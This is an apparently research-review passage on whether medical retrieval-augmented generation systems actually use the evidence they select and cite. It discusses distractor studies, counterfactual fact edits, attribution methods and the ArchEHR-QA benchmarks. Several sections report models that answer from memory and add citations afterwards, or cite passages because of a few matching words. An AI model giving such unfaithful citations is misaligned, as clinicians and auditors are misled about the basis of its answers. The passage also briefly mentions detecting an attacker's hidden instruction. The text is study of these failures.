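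| Generator | No sentences | All sentences | Gold sentences only | Most a filter could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 | 0.780 | 0.828 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.298 | 0.545 | 0.671 | 0.126 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.260 | 0.151 | 0.627 | 0.476 |

Mistral-7B did worse with all the sentences than with none, so almost any reasonable filter would help it. GPT-4o-mini performed well even though only 6.5% of the sentences were gold, and its score depended mainly on how many gold sentences it received. Li and Ouyang conclude that a selector has limited value for strong generators on clear tasks. They count Llama as a strong generator, although its gap of 0.126 is not negligible.

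The "all sentences" column represents a retriever that misses nothing. Medical retrieval falls far short of this, with 16 passages covering only 40.7% of the must-have statements. When many gold sentences were missing, raising precision sometimes lowered the quality of GPT-4o-mini's answers. Adding a filter to a weak retriever could therefore make answers worse, because the filter can only remove text.

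Imperfect labels cause a similar problem. Li and Ouyang removed one sentence per question from the gold labels, and a selector that passed on only labelled sentences then did worse than no selection. This could happen in medicine if an expert's answer omits something useful, since a filter trained on must-have statements would learn to discard passages that contain it.

GPT-5.4 lost five points on the JAMA cases, which seems to conflict with the idea that strong generators can handle noise. The explanation is probably how much each model could answer without retrieval. GPT-4o-mini needed the HotpotQA sentences, so even a cluttered set of them raised its score a great deal. GPT-5.4 could already answer most of the medical questions, so misleading passages could lower its score more than good ones could raise it.

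### Noise in the question and noise in the passages

Some experiments on distraction put the irrelevant text in the question itself, which an evidence filter would not remove, so they support filtering less than they seem to. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) did this in MedDistractQA, the main test in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*. They added a sentence to each MedQA question that used a medical term from a wrong option, either figuratively or about someone other than the patient.

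One question asks which kind of virus explains a six-year-old boy's painful urination and red urine. In an irrelevant sentence added to the question, the patient jokes that the plot of a mystery novel is as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o treated the joke as a crucial hint and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA. Across the models, such sentences lowered accuracy by up to 17.9 points, and telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference. The exam format may exaggerate the effect, because exam writers seldom include a sentence for no reason.

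Vishwanath and colleagues also ran a smaller test with retrieved text, giving each model the paragraph from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, that was most similar to the question. Changes in accuracy ranged from −10.3 to +1.9 points across models, which is direct evidence that a passage from a good source can lower accuracy. Models that lost more from the jokes also tended to lose more from the textbook, but this relationship accounted for less than a fifth of the variation between models. A model's resistance to stray remarks is therefore a weak predictor of how well it handles passages.

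In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) likewise put the noise in the question. They wrote each distracting sentence to favour a particular wrong option and kept the sentences that most misled a reference model. Nine open models, including medical and reasoning models, lost 19 to 32 points.

Blocking attention to a distractor whose position they knew brought accuracy nearly back to normal. To find an unknown one, their method, EXCISE, measures how much the model's decision depends on each sentence. Let *m* be the lead of the model's preferred option over its second choice, and *m<sub>i</sub>* the lead that remains after blocking attention to sentence *i*. The influence of that sentence is:

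$$a_i = m - m_i$$

In questions without distractors, the most influential sentence is often a key clinical finding, and always blocking it lowered accuracy by 7.9 to 10.2 points. EXCISE therefore blocks the sentence only if the model's hidden states represent it as out of place in the case. With this check, accuracy rose by 16.7 to 22.8 points on questions with distractors and fell by 1.5 to 2.1 points on those without. Deleting the chosen sentence from the text worked as well as blocking attention to it, which gives some support for removing text outright, as an evidence filter does.

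Asking the model to judge relevance itself is less safe. In one question, the patient's aunt mentions that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers. Llama-3.1-8B's written reasoning labeled the parrot a red herring but still used it as a clue, and the model chose teardrop cells instead of the correct smudge cells.

EXCISE would probably not help with the metformin passages, because it depends on the distractor being out of place and the old creatinine limit fits the patient. Hong and colleagues say that misleading guideline statements are outside its scope because they require fact-checking. EXCISE also needs a multiple-choice question and access to the model's internals.

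*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) tested how well systems could decide whether evidence supported, contradicted or did not address each of 1,752 health claims. Biomedical classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.547 from the claim alone. Their score fell to 0.386 with abstracts retrieved from PubMed and rose to 0.692 with the dataset's own reference evidence. Language models that gave only a verdict scored 0.331 from the claim alone, 0.343 with PubMed abstracts and 0.648 with the reference evidence.

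To see how much of the possible benefit retrieval delivered, Deka and Singh compared the probability that a classifier gave to the correct verdict with the claim alone (*p<sub>C</sub>*), with retrieved abstracts (*p<sub>R</sub>*) and with reference evidence (*p<sub>G</sub>*). For claims where the reference evidence helped, they averaged this ratio, limiting each value to between −1 and 1:

$$\frac{p_R - p_C}{p_G - p_C}$$

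If reference evidence raises the probability of the correct verdict from 0.4 to 0.8 and retrieved abstracts raise it to 0.5, retrieval has recovered a quarter of the benefit. This fraction averaged between −0.11 and −0.20 across the three classifiers examined, so the abstracts tended to push them away from the correct verdict. The result depended heavily on where the claims came from. Retrieval recovered 68% of the benefit for questions based on PubMed abstracts but −38% for a collection of public-health claims, probably because many of those claims need news reports or official guidance to settle them.

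The classifiers reached an F1 of 0.567 when abstracts were retrieved only for the sources where they helped, slightly above the 0.547 they reached without any abstracts. Deka and Singh identified those sources from the test results, so a real system would probably do a little worse. The Yale filter can make a similar choice for each question, since it can discard everything retrieved. But the large gap between retrieved and reference evidence suggests that retrieval often missed the right text, which filtering can't fix.

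### Why better answers are not more interpretable answers

The MedQA result for Llama-3.1-8B shows how accuracy can improve while the evidence stays obscure. Filtering raised the score by 6.6 points over conventional RAG. Of these, 3.6 points only brought the model back to what it scored with no passages:

$$70.2 - 63.6 = \underbrace{(67.2 - 63.6)}_{\text{recovered loss}} + \underbrace{(70.2 - 67.2)}_{\text{gain over no passages}} = 3.6 + 3.0$$

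A filter could recover that loss just by removing the passages that misled the model, even if the model then ignored the rest. For GPT-5.4, recovered loss accounts for the whole improvement. In the extreme case, the filter discards every passage, the generator answers correctly from parametric memory, and the log contains no evidence for the answer.

Kim and colleagues similarly do not take the rise in accuracy they found as a sign that the evidence behind the answers had become reliable, because the filter and the search step still made many errors. They also note that they judged whether cited passages were relevant, which doesn't establish whether the model used them.

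Filtering can also improve the evidence without clearly improving the answers. Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026), in *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, filtered passages for a general RAG task by whether they contained material for the answer. Human annotators confirmed that the filter tended to keep the useful passages. Two language models then judged the same answers. Filtering improved the answers according to Qwen's judgments, but made essentially no improvement according to Claude's. Multiple-choice accuracy avoids this disagreement by scoring only the chosen option, so it doesn't measure the quality of the rest of the response.

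A filter may still be worth having for its effect on answers alone. Smaller models gained the most from filtering, and hospitals can't always use the strongest models. Kim and colleagues had to use open models for the dermatology records because the data could not leave the institution's computers. Even with a strong model, limiting the damage from bad passages has some value, because a hospital that needs retrieval for its local protocols can't switch it off.

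The log could also be worth keeping even if accuracy stayed the same, since regulators want clinicians to be able to independently review the basis of a recommendation. Kim and colleagues accept that RAG might support auditing without improving accuracy. They think this would require much better evidence selection than in their own system, where more than a third of the cited passages were irrelevant.

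## Whether the answer uses the evidence that was selected

A filter can guarantee that discarded passages don't influence the answer, but the case for filtering also depends on the kept passages influencing it. A correct answer with correct citations looks the same whether the model took the facts from the passages or recalled them from training, so researchers have to change something, such as the passages, and check whether the answer changes.

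Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the claim, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the claim.

### Citations that follow a few copied words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They had it answer general-knowledge questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took a phrase the model had cited, usually about four tokens long, added it to the end of a document that did not support it, and asked the question again.

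In one case, the model correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the Rocky films and gave two citations. The researchers then added his name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, where it made no sense. The model gave the same answer and the same two citations, but also cited the Nixon passage.

| Document that received the phrase | Answers that repeated the phrase | Cited the altered document |
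|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The figure of up to 57% in the paper's abstract is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation, excluding the roughly one-third of cases in which the new answer no longer contained the phrase. The abstract describes it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness, but the experiment did not measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The two original citations for Carl Weathers, for example, may have been faithful. The experiment does show that a few matching words can be enough to attract a citation.

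Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control that used the same documents without the planted phrase. When they planted the phrase in a retrieved but uncited passage, the citation moved to that passage for 14.0% of claims on the same kind of questions and for 2.9% on questions about web text. The control rate was zero. Their figures may be lower partly because they allowed only one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to replace the original source.

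The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Counting any citation to them gave rates of 79% to 90%, but the control rate was 100%, so these high rates are not in themselves cause for alarm. Counting only citations for the claim in question left an effect of 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues also counted only those citations, so citations for other sentences do not explain their 55%, although they ran no control.

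Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. This training had not made the citations more faithful. None of the agents followed the planted phrases significantly less often than the original model, and one followed them more often on the web questions.

They acknowledge another explanation for all these results. Once the phrase is in the passage, the passage contains the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test therefore shows that citations can follow surface wording, but it can't establish that the answer came from parametric memory.

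### What triggers a citation inside the model

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that make it cite. They gave the model each question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with a similarly built sentence about something else. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the document stated that Kampala is the capital. After writing "Kampala", the model either opens a bracket for a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. They measured its preference as the difference between the two tokens' logits, the raw scores a model converts into probabilities.

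They then used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal activity from one run into the other. If copying a component's activity from the run with the relevant document makes the model more inclined to cite, that component contributes to citing. They put the effect on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

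"Clean" is the logit difference with the relevant document, "corrupted" is the difference with the irrelevant one, and "patched" is the difference after the copy. If these values are 4, −2 and 1, the score is 3/6, so the patch restored half of the preference for citing.

The model appeared to link "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. Patching the activity at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break citing, even though the question had the same wording in both runs. Many components contributed to citing. Disrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%.

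The model's internal state at the answer word was not among the places that most affected the citation, though it should matter a great deal if the citation reflected how the model arrived at its answer. Making the components involved in citing 20% stronger restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names, and can run in parallel with answering.

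They did not trace how the model produces the answer itself, so they can't show how far the two processes overlap. The design may also exaggerate the role of names, because matching "Uganda" was enough to tell the relevant document from an unrelated one. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. The metformin passages present a similar difficulty because all five name the drug. If a medical model relied on matching names, it would be as likely to cite the old creatinine limit as the current rule.

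### Changing a fact and asking again

A counterfactual edit tests the answer more directly than the citation. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used it on a large scale:

1. They found a number, often a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages.
2. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one.
3. They asked the same question again.

They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the new answer gave the false number, and from memory if it gave the original number. They discarded answers that gave neither.

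Asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5-7B dated the film to 1977 but cited three passages edited to give the year as 1952. Asked when Apple made the first iPhone, it followed the edited passages and answered June 29, 1967. Although this answer is wrong, it shows that the model took the year from the passage.

They ran the test on 800 general-knowledge questions with five models from the Qwen2.5 family and one from the Llama family:

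| Model | Claims from memory | Share of those with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% |

In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, claims from memory had citations about as often as claims from the passages, so readers could not use a missing citation as a sign that a claim came from memory. Larger Qwen models generally relied on memory more than smaller ones, but Llama-3.1-8B did so about twice as often as a Qwen model of similar size.

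The rates also depend on how far the edit moves the number. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers from memory was 4.6% when the date moved by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A model is often right to reject a date that is off by more than a century, so the larger edits partly measure whether it can detect implausible values. For the metformin rule, changing the limit from 30 to 25 would be a better test than changing it to 300.

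In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B reported the false value but flagged it as doubtful. For example, it wrote that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029 and added that the dates seemed unusually high. Abbas and colleagues counted these claims as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. A doctor would probably find such a warning more useful than either number alone.

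This kind of test is easy to get wrong. In their first version, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text. A model that took 2016 from the title would then be counted as answering from memory. Annotators who judged 97 cases without seeing the labels disagreed with 18 of the labels, 15 of them because of the unedited titles. After Abbas and colleagues edited the titles too and dropped cases where the question contained the number, the rate of answers counted as coming from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. A medical version would also have to account for headings, tables and the patient's own details.

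### Finding claims from memory without an edit

Editing and rerunning every answer takes a lot of computation, so Abbas and colleagues also looked for detectors that need less. They measured each detector by AUROC, which here is the chance that it rates a random claim from memory as more suspect than a random claim from the passages.

Entailment models, which judge whether one text implies another, are a standard tool for checking support, but they did no better than chance. The main one averaged 0.51 across the six models.

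Abbas and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model answering from memory cites a passage that matches its answer. The argument is convincing for ordinary passages, which usually match the model's memory.

But it doesn't explain this result, because the edit had removed the original number from the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 memory claims had its number in the passage it cited, while 96.5% of the cited claims from passages did. A plain text search would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment model failed to detect the mismatch and, on average, rated the memory claims as better supported. The experiment therefore also reveals a more basic weakness in automatic support checkers, which can fail to catch a wrong number, and this would be dangerous when the number is a dose.

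The best detectors compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages. One used entropy, *H*, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{without passages}} - H_{\text{with passages}}$$

If the model is already confident without the passages, they can reduce its uncertainty only slightly, so a small *ΔH* suggests that the answer came from memory. The best such signals reached a mean AUROC of about 0.79 when the detector was given the number to examine. When it had to search the whole answer from Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

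Even the better figure mostly reflects how well the detector identifies numbers that the model could produce without passages. The detector is much worse at identifying whether the model used its memory to answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without passages for 220 claims. When the passages gave a different number, it followed the passages for 191 of these claims and answered from memory for only 29 (13.2%). Answers from memory were rarer for the other claims, at 2.9%. Among the 220 claims, the detector's AUROC was only 0.65.

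The same 191 cases show why a low rate in the table is weak evidence that the model normally bases its answers on the passages. The edit created a conflict between the passages and what the model had learned in training, and the model followed the passages. The original run had no such conflict, so the model could have taken the number from either source.

Abbas and colleagues then asked whether flagging suspicious claims would be worthwhile. If missing a claim from memory costs *c* times as much as a false alarm, flagging pays only when:

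$$\text{precision} > \frac{1}{1 + c}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are right, and the best precision on any model was 0.45. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.25. With that weighting, flagging reduced the total weighted error by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but did not reduce it for three of the six models. A false alarm takes up a doctor's time checking a sound citation, so a miss may well be much worse in medicine, but the benefit would still depend heavily on the model.

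### Deleting, editing or intervening

Another way to test a passage is to delete it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences from the prompt and record how probable the original answer remains. They then fit a simple model to the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here *p* is the probability of the original answer, *b* is a constant, and *v<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if sentence *i* stays in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* estimates how much the sentence contributes. Because usually only a few sentences matter, the method pushes most weights to zero, which lets it work with few runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

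Deletion works well when the model could not have produced the text without the deleted source. When an attacker had hidden an instruction in the context, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Deletion works poorly for facts that the model may already know. Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on their claims from Qwen2.5-7B, and it distinguished claims based on the model's memory from claims based on the passages with an AUROC of 0.507, where 0.5 is chance.

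If the passage on stopping metformin below an eGFR of 30 is deleted, the answer may still give 30. The model may have drawn the number from its training both times, or from the passage the first time and from its training the second. If two passages give the limit, deleting either one may change nothing because the other remains. For questions that need several pieces of evidence, Jain and Vedam (2026) found in *CUE-R* that removing two supporting passages together did far more damage than removing either alone, so testing passages one at a time can understate how much the answer depends on them jointly.

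The three kinds of test therefore answer different questions:

| Test | What a clear effect shows | What remains open | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a passage | The answer depended on having that passage | Whether the model used a passage it could have done without | Control of the prompt; token probabilities for ContextCite |
| Edit a fact | The passage can determine that part of the answer | Whether it did so when passage and memory agreed | Control of the prompt |
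| Patch internal activity | Certain components affect the answer or citation | Whether they carry information from the passage, unless researchers trace that too | The model's internals |

For a hospital that uses a closed model, editing a fact in the evidence is probably the most informative test. If the answer changes to match the edit, the model can take that fact from its evidence. If the answer keeps the original fact, the citation beside it is misleading in at least that run. Patching could in principle show how information from a passage reaches the answer in a single run, but van Dort and Heuss traced only the decision to cite, and only for short factual questions.

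### Paired tests with medical evidence

These experiments used general questions. Apart from Command-R+, the models in the main tests of citing and memory had at most 14 billion parameters. Applying their results to medical systems is therefore an inference, although two medical studies also tested the effect of changing the evidence.

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) used 203 questions from systematic reviews, each asking how a treatment compared with an alternative. They gave nine models, including Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-5-mini, the underlying trial reports, but replaced the treatment with a made-up word, a mismatched drug, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The models mostly reached the same conclusions as before. Even when they were prompted to be sceptical, no model's average share of "uncertain" answers rose by as much as 13 percentage points.

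The made-up words are the most informative because a model can't have learned in training whether "blirbex" works. Its answers probably came largely from the reports, unless it recognised the original trials. This suggests that medical evidence can strongly shape an answer. But Mo and colleagues also replaced the treatment in the question, so the reports did not contradict a remembered answer to that question. Their results therefore don't show how often a model would answer from memory when a medical passage contradicts it.

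Relying on evidence also has a disadvantage. Models accepted, usually without comment, trial reports in which heroin or mustard gas replaced a real treatment. A filter that keeps a bad passage can do more harm when the generator follows its passages closely.

Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index* (2026), tested four commercial models on 119 lung cancer cases from a public research collection. They gave each model identical prompts with and without the evidence for each case. The index is the share of a model's unsupported content that disappears when the model receives the evidence. If unsupported claims fell from 40 to 10, the index would be 0.75.

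With evidence, the models had fairly similar rates of supported claims, from 81.9% to 93.2%. The index ranged from 0.336 to 0.984, so models with similar support rates differed greatly in how much the evidence changed their output.

A low index can have two causes, however. The model may repeat the same content whether or not it has evidence, or it may refuse to answer without evidence and so have little unsupported content to remove. To distinguish these cases, Gonehal and colleagues measured how much the model's outputs with and without evidence overlapped in meaning. For GPT-5.4-mini the overlap was 3.2%, which they interpret as appropriate refusal.

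A model with a high index can still be unsafe. Gemini 3 Flash made unsupported claims in 91.5% of cases without evidence, compared with 64.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its support rate with evidence was also lower. Given these figures, depending more on evidence would not make Gemini 3 Flash the better choice. The index also describes a model's behaviour over many cases, so a doctor can't use it to check whether a particular statement came from a passage.

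### What a filter changes

If the filter works, the answer can come only from the question, the kept passages and the model's memory, which makes the deletion test more practical. Two kept passages give only four combinations to try (both, either one alone, or neither), whereas 16 passages give 65,536. Trying all four would also show whether the answer depends on the two passages jointly, and the run with neither would show whether the model could have answered from memory.

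A filter may also reduce misplaced citations by removing passages that are on topic but unhelpful. The phrases that Wallat and colleagues planted drew far more citations in such passages than in unrelated ones. But if the generator receives only relevant passages, almost any citation it adds will look reasonable, even when it recalled the answer from training. Better-looking citations would therefore be weak evidence that the model had used the passages.

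There is also no sign that giving a model fewer passages makes it rely on them more. Abbas and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B one, three, five or ten passages, and the share of claims that came from the model's memory stayed between 7.7% and 9.3%, with no significant difference. They varied the number of passages but not their relevance, so this is only indirect evidence about filtering.

The assumption that an answer rests on the selected passages is safest for new or local information. If the answer correctly reports a potassium result from this morning or a hospital protocol written last week, and the detail is too specific to guess, the model almost certainly took it from the evidence. The assumption is weakest for established medical knowledge, which the model may have learned in training and for which a correct citation is easiest to add afterwards.

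## What benchmarks of evidence selection show about faithfulness

Researchers have to run a model several times for each answer to test whether the answer depends on its evidence. Benchmarks of evidence selection are much easier to run, because people label the relevant texts once and a program can then compare any filter's choices with those labels. The resulting score is easy to mistake for a measure of faithfulness, and it is called "Factuality" in one prominent medical benchmark.

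### What the score measures

Researchers build a benchmark of evidence selection by collecting questions, pairing each with candidate texts, and asking people with medical training to label the texts that a good answer needs.

Suppose that a wider search for the metformin question returns ten passages, and doctors label four of them as relevant. These cover continuing treatment below an eGFR of 45, stopping below 30, the change from creatinine to eGFR, and how often to test kidney function. The filter keeps five passages. It misses the one on testing and includes two distractors, the old creatinine limit and the rule on starting treatment. Three of its five choices are therefore correct:

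$$\text{precision} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.60, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

Suppose two generators receive the same five passages. One takes its answer from them. The other answers from the 2016 rule, which it learned in training, and adds citations because the prompt requires them. Both write that the patient need not stop automatically but should stop if her eGFR falls below 30, and both cite the right passage.

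| | Generator that reads the passages | Generator that answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Selection F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Limit in the answer | 30 | 30 |
| Does the cited passage support it? | Yes | Yes |
| Limit in the answer after changing 30 to 25 in the passage | 25 | 30 |

Only the counterfactual edit separates the two generators, and a selection benchmark doesn't include one. The selection score can't differ between them, because it depends only on the kept set *S* and the labelled set *G*:

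$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|S \cap G|}{|S| + |G|}$$

The answer doesn't appear in this formula, so the filter would score 0.67 even if no generator ever ran.

The doctors' labels don't show which passages influenced a model's answer either. The doctors chose the passages that a good answer should rest on, without observing how any model reached its answer. Agreement with them measures plausibility, meaning whether the selection looks right to an expert, but a passage that no doctor would choose can still strongly influence an answer.

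### Selecting sentences from hospital notes

ArchEHR-QA is the shared task that Kovács and colleagues entered with their system for building answers from extracts. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025, *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*) built its 134 cases by pairing each question, which a patient had posted on a public health forum, with notes about a similar patient from intensive care or an emergency department. Because the two patients were different people, the two researchers adjusted details in the question, for example by changing "mother" to "father".

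Annotators labelled each sentence in the notes as essential, supplementary or not relevant. An average case has about 26 sentences, of which 6.6 are essential and 5.2 supplementary. The builders had already cut most paragraphs with nothing relevant, so selecting evidence from a full record would be harder.

In the case of the man with the ruptured aneurysm, the essential sentences describe the rupture and the emergency operation. The clinician cites both in the reference answer, but adds that the patient will die unless surgeons repair a rupture immediately, which is general medical knowledge that isn't in the notes. Even the reference answer therefore combines the notes with outside knowledge, and the selection score doesn't measure how much of an answer comes from each.

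Under strict scoring, only essential sentences count as correct. Lenient scoring also accepts supplementary ones. The main ranking uses strict "micro" F1, which pools the sentences from all cases before computing precision and recall. Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2026), in *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, report the highest score of the 2026 edition, 63.7%, for their system Neural1.5. These were the four best teams on the 47 test cases, with their ranks in the separate contest for writing answers:

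| Team | Strict precision | Strict recall | Strict F1 | Lenient F1 | Rank for answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural1.5 | 60.2% | 67.6% | 63.7% | 72.4% | 4 |
| OptiMed | 56.7% | 71.3% | 63.2% | 72.2% | 6 |
| UIC-AIHealth4All | 59.3% | 67.0% | 62.9% | 70.4% | 9 |
| Yale-DM-Lab | 52.3% | 75.7% | 61.9% | 71.6% | 13 |

Neural1.5 uses GPT-4.1 to classify the sentences five times and keeps those that at least three runs label essential. Its precision rises to 77.8% under lenient scoring, so many of the selections otherwise scored as incorrect were useful background.

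The differences between these teams are too small to mean much. If the test cases resemble the rest of the dataset, they contain about 300 essential sentences, and one percentage point of recall is about three sentences. The labels are also uncertain. Clinicians who reviewed the initial labels agreed with 77.1% of them, and a further reviewer agreed with 84.7% of the revised ones. All of these reviewers could see the labels they were checking, so independent annotators would probably have agreed less.

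*Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) reports that the ranking of entries changed after the labels were revised. The team ArgHiTZ had the best strict F1 on the preliminary labels, at 60.5%, but scored 50.1% on the revised labels and came twelfth.

Good selection also didn't ensure good answers. With the preliminary labels, ArgHiTZ ranked 22nd of 24 teams for the relevance of its answers. In 2026, WisPerMed had the best answers but ranked only 12th for selection. The two rankings clearly measure different things, although the organisers judged answers by automatic comparison with reference texts, which is a rough guide to quality.

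"Factuality" is a misleading name for selection F1. Soni and Demner-Fushman read a sample of answers and found some that cited relevant sentences but misreported their content. Such an answer can still get full marks for "Factuality" because the score depends only on which sentences the answer cites.

Some systems also let the generator read sentences that the selector had rejected. Hosen, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, gave the generator the full note along with the selected sentences, as a "safety net" for references that the selection left unclear. Irankhah and Fodeh (2026), in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, also included the full note. This may improve the answers, but it removes the only guarantee that explicit selection offers, which is that rejected sentences cannot influence the answer.

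Hosen and colleagues claim that the overlap in medical concepts between their system's answers and the reference answers proves that the system kept strictly to the selected evidence. The overlap score was 38.7%, but even a perfect score wouldn't prove this, because the right concepts could have come from the selected sentences, the rest of the note or the model's training.

### How much correct evidence raised one team's score

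In *UTSA-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Shields-Menard, Reimers and colleagues (2025) replaced their system's evidence selection with the correct labels on the 20 development cases. The overall score rose from 42.4 to 74.6, which suggests that the generator uses the evidence it receives. They concluded that accurate selection is critical for good answers.

Most of that increase was automatic. The overall score is the average of strict selection F1 and answer relevance, and a system that uses the correct labels has an F1 of 100 by definition. The gain splits as follows:

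$$74.6 - 42.4 \approx \underbrace{\frac{100 - 52.7}{2}}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\frac{49.2 - 32.1}{2}}_{\text{answers}} \approx 23.7 + 8.5$$

Almost three-quarters of the gain would have appeared even if the answers had stayed exactly the same.

The remaining 8.5 points are also partly circular. The organisers had no clinician-written answers during development, so they scored relevance against the essential sentences and the questions. Shields-Menard and colleagues' system copied the selected sentences into the answer if they fitted within 75 words, and otherwise had a language model summarize them. When it was given the correct labels, the system therefore sometimes copied part of the reference text into its answer.

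Soni and Demner-Fushman tested a simple program that answers by copying the sentences most similar to the question. It got the highest relevance score of any method, 45.0%, when the reference was the essential sentences and the question, but only 30.3%, near the bottom, when the reference was clinicians' answers. In the 2025 competition, the team DMIS Lab fell from first to last place for relevance when the organisers switched to clinicians' answers.

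Better evidence may still have improved the answers from Shields-Menard and colleagues' system. Testing this would require comparing both the answers written from correct selections and those written from imperfect selections against what clinicians wrote, with selection F1 left out of the total.

### Drafting the answer before choosing the evidence

Of the 24 teams that described their 2025 systems, 20 selected evidence first and then wrote the answer. The reverse order can score just as well. Soni and Demner-Fushman compared three ways of prompting the same models. The "together" version wrote the answer and its citations at once. The "answer first" version wrote the answer and added citations in a separate step. The "evidence first" version wrote the answer from sentences that a filter had already selected. These are their strict F1 scores for the cited sentences, on 100 cases:

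| Model | Together | Answer first | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.7% | 47.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 4 | 50.0% | 51.8% | 42.2% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 42.4% | 47.7% | 42.2% |

Every model scored best when it added citations after finishing its answer. The model had the notes while writing the answer, so it may have used the sentences it later cited, but the score doesn't measure whether it did. A system can therefore score higher on this benchmark by justifying its answer after the fact.

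Soni and Demner-Fushman's weak "evidence first" results show that a poor filter hurts performance, and a better one might put "evidence first" ahead. Their filter ranked sentences by similarity to the question, but a sentence can explain why a patient needed surgery without resembling the question. Their conclusion that restricting the evidence in advance holds the model back is therefore too broad.

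Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, built the answer-first idea into the selector itself. Their system came third in 2026, with a strict F1 of 62.9%. It works in three stages:

1. A model reads the full note and drafts one or more answers, citing sentences by number.
2. The model receives the drafts and the note, and classifies each sentence. A sentence is essential only if removing it would leave the drafts unsupported.
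3. The model writes the final answer from the essential sentences, and optionally the supplementary ones.

They argue that it is easier to judge which sentences the model relied on for an answer than to judge relevance in the abstract. But in the second stage, the model has only the note and the finished drafts, with no record of what it relied on while drafting. It can judge which sentences support the drafts, which is a reasonable way to find supporting evidence but doesn't reveal what produced them.

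The system writes its final answer after selecting the evidence, so it does more than attach citations to a finished text. But it uses its drafts to determine which evidence is essential. Suppose it received the metformin passages and drafted "stop metformin, because her creatinine is above 1.4". It would then treat the old creatinine limit as essential, but not the advice on continuing below 45, because the draft doesn't depend on it. The selection would be one-sided in the same way as one made by a dominant selector.

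A benchmark would catch this mistake, because doctors would have labelled different passages as essential. It can't detect the same procedure when the draft from memory happens to be right, because the system would then select the correct passages and score as high an F1 as one that had worked from the evidence.

Arvan and colleagues say that drafting the answer first improved selection over direct classification, but they give no score for a direct classifier. Their score rose from 59.7% for their best single run on the test set to 62.9%, and they credit most of that gain to a vote among seven varied runs. Neural1.5 classified sentences directly, using an older model, and scored slightly higher. So there is no good evidence that drafting first improved selection, though it didn't prevent a high rank. Because of the vote, the scored selection may also differ from the sentences behind any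 single answer.

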